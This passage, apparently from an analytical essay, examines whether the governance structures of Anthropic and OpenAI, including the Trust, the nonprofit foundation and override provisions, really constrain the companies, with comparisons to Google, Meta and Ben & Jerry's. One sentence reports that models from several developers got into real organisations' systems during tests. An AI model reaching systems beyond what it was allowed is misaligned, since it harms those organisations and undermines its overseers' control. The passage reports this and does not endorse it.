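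The Trust's directors could have pressed for Anthropic to slow down alone. There is no public sign that they did, and they had lost their majority on the board in May. The trustees might also have agreed with management that slowing down alone was unwise.

At both companies, the formal checks apply mainly to model releases, which may be too late to prevent the danger that most worries Christiano. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, they could do harm inside a company before the company releases them. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some models it uses only internally, and the OpenAI Foundation says OpenAI's committee oversees safety practices across the whole company. But a guardian who wanted to stop a training run would have to act much earlier, and with much less evidence, than one who wanted to stop a launch.

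### Do Google and Meta behave worse?

If mission-bound structures improve conduct, Anthropic and OpenAI should behave better than Google and Meta, which don't have them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, grades AI developers on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The summer 2025 edition gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each.

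The two companies with mission-bound structures came first and second, as the defenders would expect. But Google was close behind OpenAI and well ahead of Meta, even though Google and Meta are both ordinary companies. This suggests that something other than corporate form explains much of the difference.

The index also gives credit for company structure, which is what the comparison is meant to test. In its notes on this indicator in the winter 2025 edition, the institute describes Anthropic's structure as "finetuned for the ability to handle extreme events with humanity’s interests in mind" and cites Anthropic's own account of the Trust. It gives Google and Meta a single line each, saying that they are for-profit companies. A developer could raise its score by adopting a structure that never changed a decision. A fairer comparison would leave this indicator out and look only at conduct,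 such as testing, security and how the company handles incidents.

Even then, the sample would be tiny. The winter 2025 edition covers eight developers, and only OpenAI and Anthropic still have mission-bound structures. The companies also chose those structures, and founders who worry about AI are more likely both to create a trust and to spend money on safety, so the two could go together even if the trust did nothing. Other differences could push the results the opposite way. For example, Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to keep raising money from investors, which may have made it harder for them to be cautious.

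The record of accidents in 2026 doesn't separate the two groups either. eWeek reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models got into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit, and Meta has neither.

Following a single company as its guardians gain or lose power would be more informative, because its founders, staff and business stay roughly the same. So far the periods are too short. The Trust's directors held their first majority for about five weeks, and could win another only after the share sale brought new board arrangements. OpenAI has had its current structure since October 2025, and its first safety pause and its shelved model both came later. But its models also became far more dangerous over the same year, which would have given any management more reason to stop.

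## Is a weak structure evidence of pretence?

The strong version of the governance-washing charge is that founders never wanted the structure to change their company's decisions. That may be true where it rarely has, but the structure's weakness can't prove it, because honest founders also build weak structures.

There are three plausible explanations for a mission-bound structure that doesn't constrain the company. The founders may have been pretending, wanting the reputation without the constraint. They may have been sincere, but investors, staff and competitors gradually weakened the structure. Or they may have compromised, giving the mission and investors some protection each, knowing that neither would be fully protected.

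These explanations lead to different expectations about what a company hides, when its structure changes and who gains.

| | Pretence | Erosion | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The company hides the weak points from the start | It publishes a strong design, then grows quieter as the design weakens | It discloses the weak points and gives reasons for them |
| Timing | It adopts the structure when it needs trust and drops it when trust matters less | Changes follow funding rounds, staff revolts or rivals' advances | The weak points date from the beginning, before any dispute |
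| Who gains | The people already in control | Whoever applied the pressure | Guardians and investors each get something |

Real cases rarely fit one category. OpenAI announced its profit cap in 2019, but the press, not the company, revealed that the cap would rise by 20% a year. That looks like pretence, or at least reluctance to discuss the subject. The company removed the cap openly. Altman told employees in May 2025 that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. SoftBank had made new funding conditional on the change, and investors and staff stood to gain from it, so this part looks like erosion. Some former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, objected and urged a federal court to take the limits of OpenAI's original nonprofit form seriously.

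Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that its Trust had an override provision and explained why, as a company making a compromise would. But it withheld the size of the majority needed for an override, which is harder to explain as part of a compromise.

### How sincere companies drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in a 2017 paper about companies with many small shareholders. If a company avoids a profitable but polluting process, a bidder who plans to pollute can offer a high price for its shares. Many shareholders would rather keep the company clean, but each owns too little to affect the outcome, so they sell. Directors who foresee this adopt the polluting process first, to raise profits and keep the bidder away. Many directors also believe they have a legal duty to maximize shareholder value, so a company can drift even without a bidder, and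 even if everyone involved sincerely wanted it to stay clean.

Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could resist by putting protective clauses in the charter, issuing shares with unequal votes, or setting up a board like a charitable foundation's. All of these take power from ordinary shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic later did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that the two companies were guarding against the wrong people. Both were private when it appeared, so a bidder had no crowd of small shareholders to tempt. It argues that more danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold valuable stakes in a company and also provide something it can't operate without.

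Employees on a fixed salary have some reason to prefer caution, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails, while the owners get most of the gains if it succeeds. Paying them in shares gives them a reason to gamble. AI researchers also worry less than most people about losing a job, since rivals are eager to hire them. Start-ups pay in shares anyway because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them.

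Large sums were at stake at OpenAI. In February 2024 employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. That is a rise of about 176%, not the nearly 300% the chapter gives. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, outside investors were backing out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value the company at zero. Microsoft was a superstakeholder too, because it owned a large stake and supplied OpenAI's computing power.

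*Amoral Drift* rightly treats this account of the crisis as partly speculative. Employees may have supported Altman out of loyalty, or because the board never gave them a convincing reason for dismissing him. Comparing employees who held large stakes with those who held small ones might help separate these motives, but almost all of them threatened to leave, so there is little variation to study. The chapter finds no easy answer to the question of whether OpenAI's founders were ever committed to safe AI.

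Since its listing, Anthropic has had many small shareholders, but the founders hold 50.1% of general votes, which makes a hostile bid nearly hopeless, much as Hart and Zingales recommended. Its employees also have special voting stock. If Mowshowitz is right that employees and founders can together end the Trust, Anthropic has given a formal vote on the Trust's survival to the kind of people the chapter presents as a concern.

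The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. A board that was itself drifting from the mission could set easy targets, so the chapter proposes that an outside referee, similar to Anthropic's Trust, measure safety instead. The timing is harder to fix, because such awards usually pay out after about three years and the harm from a researcher's work might appear much later.

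Another remedy is to pay staff and suppliers in cash and raise money through debt tied to the mission. A company might sell bonds that it has to repay only if it misses its social goals, or low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Abandoning the mission would then cost the shareholders money. But few investors will accept a low return for the public's sake on the scale that AI development requires.

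### The price of staying at the frontier

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, written two weeks after the OpenAI crisis, Tallarita (2023) argued that companies needing such large investments will find the profit motive hard to restrain, even with "creative governance structures". Tallarita thought good corporate governance could help for a while, but that catastrophic risks call for the kind of extraordinary legal controls that governments apply to nuclear weapons. Hinks (2023) summarized Tallarita's conclusion in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, writing that it will be too late for a board to help once AI has become uncontrollable.

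Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, reach a similar view, but their concern is the integrity of the knowledge that AI companies produce, since the public increasingly relies on chatbots for information. They are sceptical of hybrid companies, which "ostensibly" combine profit with public-interest commitments. They consider the influence of directors appointed to protect the public largely symbolic, because these directors usually have neither shareholders behind them nor money to withhold. That description fits the OpenAI board of 2023 better than today's OpenAI Foundation, which has a large stake and the power to dismiss directors.

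Some people concerned about AI safety argue that only companies that maximize profit can stay at the frontier. They reason that a cautious developer needs the best models to study their dangers and attract good researchers, but only technology giants and large investors can pay for the computing power. These backers won't spend billions on a model that the developer might withhold for the good of humanity, because they could fund a less scrupulous rival instead. The developer must therefore behave like any other business or fall behind. Its executives can even say that this serves the mission, since a company without money can't do safety research.

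The strict version of this argument looks wrong. Anthropic kept its Trust and still completed a record share sale. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that investors offered OpenAI more than the $6.5 billion it sought in 2024, when a nonprofit still controlled the company and capped their returns. Investors evidently accept some risk that a company will put its mission first. The argument is also hard to disprove, because almost any cautious decision might prove profitable later. A milder version, that investors will tolerate a mission only while it costs them little, fits SoftBank's demand fairly well.

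If the milder version is right, it weakens the case for pretence. Competition would remove or soften any structure that put a company at too great a disadvantage, so the surviving companies would have weak structures whether or not their founders were honest.

### When guardians do too much

All these writers worry that mission guardians will give in to pressure. Fried and Reiter agree that they might, but think the opposite danger has received too little attention. They call guardians "agents without principals", because investors can't dismiss them and the humanity they are supposed to serve can't instruct them. Guardians may sacrifice too little profit, or may sacrifice a great deal and also damage their own cause. Fried and Reiter call the second outcome "double trouble", and their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

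Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and wanted it to serve people as well as make money. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it the next year and agreed to an unusual board to close the deal. Unilever could appoint two of the 11 directors. The other nine were independent, chose their own successors, and had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

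The two sides kept their disagreements private for about 20 years. The independent directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 to keep open a Vermont factory it had planned to close.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The independent directors wanted to stop sales in the territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so the licensee could not stop selling there while continuing to sell in Israel. Unilever's chief executive for the brand added a sentence to the announcement promising to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the independent directors publicly disowned that promise.

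At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Unilever also faced lawsuits in Israel and the United States. The independent directors had set out to end Avi Zinger's temporary licence, but in June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent ownership of the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

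They sued Unilever the following month. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to give $5 million over two years to human rights groups and to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. The parties soon disputed those promises too, and the directors sued again in 2024. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner introduced a nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two colleagues, and the other independent directors resigned. They are challenging the changes in court.

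Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis. The directors endangered the investors' money, apparently in part for safety, but Altman stayed. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the company's more safety-minded researchers, eventually left and founded competing companies. Fried told Gioino that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety". Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors who answer to people with money at risk.

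Fried and Reiter don't expect another crisis at OpenAI soon. The company presumably chose its current directors to behave differently, and competitors have caught up, so holding back one company's models would achieve less. But Unilever's arrangement also worked tolerably for two decades before new directors and new politics disrupted it, so Fried and Reiter expect the risk at OpenAI to grow.

### Why they favour an override

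Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because, in the version they studied, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust. They expect the trustees, and the directors the trustees choose, to push for the mission but not so hard that they provoke that majority. In a real emergency, investors would probably leave the Trust alone, because they don't want a catastrophe either and would fear public anger or government action.

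Fried and Reiter also found a lesser-known limit on the Trust. Under the charter in force when they wrote, some decisions needed either the votes of 61% of directors or the approval of a particular director chosen by investors. The Trust's four of seven seats come to 57%, which is below that threshold. The list of decisions was in a private agreement, so this rule might have mattered a great deal or hardly at all.

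Fried and Reiter accept that an override makes trustees less likely to do too much but more likely to do too little, because they can lose their positions. Their confidence about emergencies also seems optimistic, because people would probably disagree about whether a situation was an emergency. If a model might be dangerous but had not yet hurt anyone, investors could sincerely conclude that the trustees were overreacting and vote to abolish the Trust.

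Their paper is dated 3 May 2026, before Anthropic created its new share classes. If the founders and employees now hold the power to end the Trust, the argument that an override protects investors from reckless guardians holds, at best, only when the founders agree with the investors. In some ways the founders now resemble guardians, since shareholders can't remove them and they say they will put the mission first. But they own a lot of stock, which gives them more reason than the trustees to care about its price.

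### How much can three companies prove?

Fried and Reiter could find only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission may sharply conflict with profit. Two had crises, and the third was young and untested. Fried and Reiter admit that such arrangements might sometimes work indefinitely.

Fried and Reiter's list is short partly because of the companies they exclude. They leave out Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors of the relevant kind. They also leave out Hershey, the chocolate maker, which is controlled by a trust that funds a school, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, which is controlled by a foundation. The trust and the foundation need profits to fund their good works, so they have little reason to come into conflict with investors. The distinction is fair, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that foundation-owned companies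 usually do about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with less risk, and that the scarcer evidence on their social performance is also fairly good. Evidently, guardians who answer to nobody don't necessarily ruin a company, at least when its mission and its profits are aligned. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI makes the foundation somewhat more like Hershey's trust.

The two failures are also less clear than they first appear. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the Israel announcement, and Gioino puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever had also published disappointing results, and a press report that Fried and Reiter cite blamed rising commodity prices. Nobody can say how much of the loss the ice cream dispute caused. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one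 of the disputes in the paper.)

The outcome in Israel may also show that the independent directors had too little power. They lost because Unilever could transfer the business over their objections, and a guardian with a veto could have stopped the transfer. If the independent review at OpenAI was right that the directors did not dismiss Altman over safety, it is not clear that they achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter reply that the damage was the same whatever the motive, and that people's motives are often hidden, "sometimes even from themselves".

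The Unilever case does count against one simple form of the pretence theory, because it shows that a company's hopes when it creates guardians don't determine what later guardians will do. Unilever accepted the independent directors as a condition of a purchase. For 20 years an outsider might have thought they were there for show, but then they used their powers and caused Unilever a great deal of trouble.

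Guardians are also rare. If they were an easy way to look responsible, more companies would have them, just as many companies in the 1980s adopted incentive plans that they never used. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati installed guardians at their own companies, though both had seen the arrangement from the inside. This suggests that founders expect guardians to have real drawbacks. Fried argues that OpenAI's nonprofit origins limited its options and that no one ever chose its arrangement as the best one available. Anthropic could have chosen any structure and still accepted a Trust that, in Fried's words, "can throw sand in the gears".

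### What an override provision tells us about motive

An override provision is only weak evidence that a company is pretending, because honest founders may also include one if they fear bad guardians. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 companies have mission-bound structures, half run by pretenders and half by sincere founders. If 90% of the pretenders include an override because they want a way out, and 80% of the sincere founders include one to protect against mistakes, then 170 companies have an override. Of these, 90 (53%) are pretending, barely more than the 50% among all 200 companies.

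Now suppose that 30% of pretenders would abandon their structure without announcing it, but only 5% of sincere companies would. Of the same 200 companies, 30 pretenders and five sincere ones would do this, so a company that did it would have a 30 in 35 chance, or 86%, of being a pretender.

Most pretenders in this example never leave quietly, but a quiet exit is still much better evidence of pretence than an override, because sincere companies so rarely leave that way. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often pretenders take an action than sincere companies do.

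| Invented starting belief that a company is pretending | After finding an override | After an unannounced exit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 86% |
| 10% | 11% | 40% |

Someone who trusted the company more at the start would still have doubts after a quiet exit, but would not yet think pretence was the more likely explanation.

The real percentages are unknown. xAI dropped its benefit-corporation status without announcing it, but its own lawyer kept describing it as a benefit corporation in court, which suggests that carelessness played a part. If 15% of sincere companies were that careless, a quiet exit would raise a 50% belief that a company is pretending to only 67%. An override should count as somewhat stronger evidence of pretence if the company conceals its terms than if it publishes them.

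### Misleading people without lying

The weak version of the charge requires only that people trust a company more than its structure justifies. Consider an engineer who turns down a better-paid job to work for a developer with a board of guardians. If the guardians can't stop a dangerous release, the engineer has given up the money for very little, even if the founders meant well. A legislator who votes against stricter rules because a company seems well governed makes a similar mistake that affects many more people.

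A structure that weakens over time can mislead people especially easily, because the company's early claims about it may have been true. Founders describe a strong structure, and journalists repeat the description. A series of changes then weakens the structure, but these changes get less attention than the original announcement.

A compromise can also mislead if the company advertises its protections for the mission but leaves those for investors in the small print. A sincere company can avoid this by describing the structure's limits as prominently as its powers. Few recruitment pages or press releases include a caveat like the one in Gadinis's (2026) lecture slides on AI and corporate law, that the legal form "widens the freedom to choose" the mission but "never guarantees the choice".

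Intent can also change after a company creates its structure. Founders may at first make an honest mistake and overestimate how strong the structure is. Once a lawyer, a critic or a crisis has shown them the weakness, they can repair it, disclose it or go on accepting the credit. If they knowingly do the last, the strong version of the charge begins to apply, even if they were sincere at the start.
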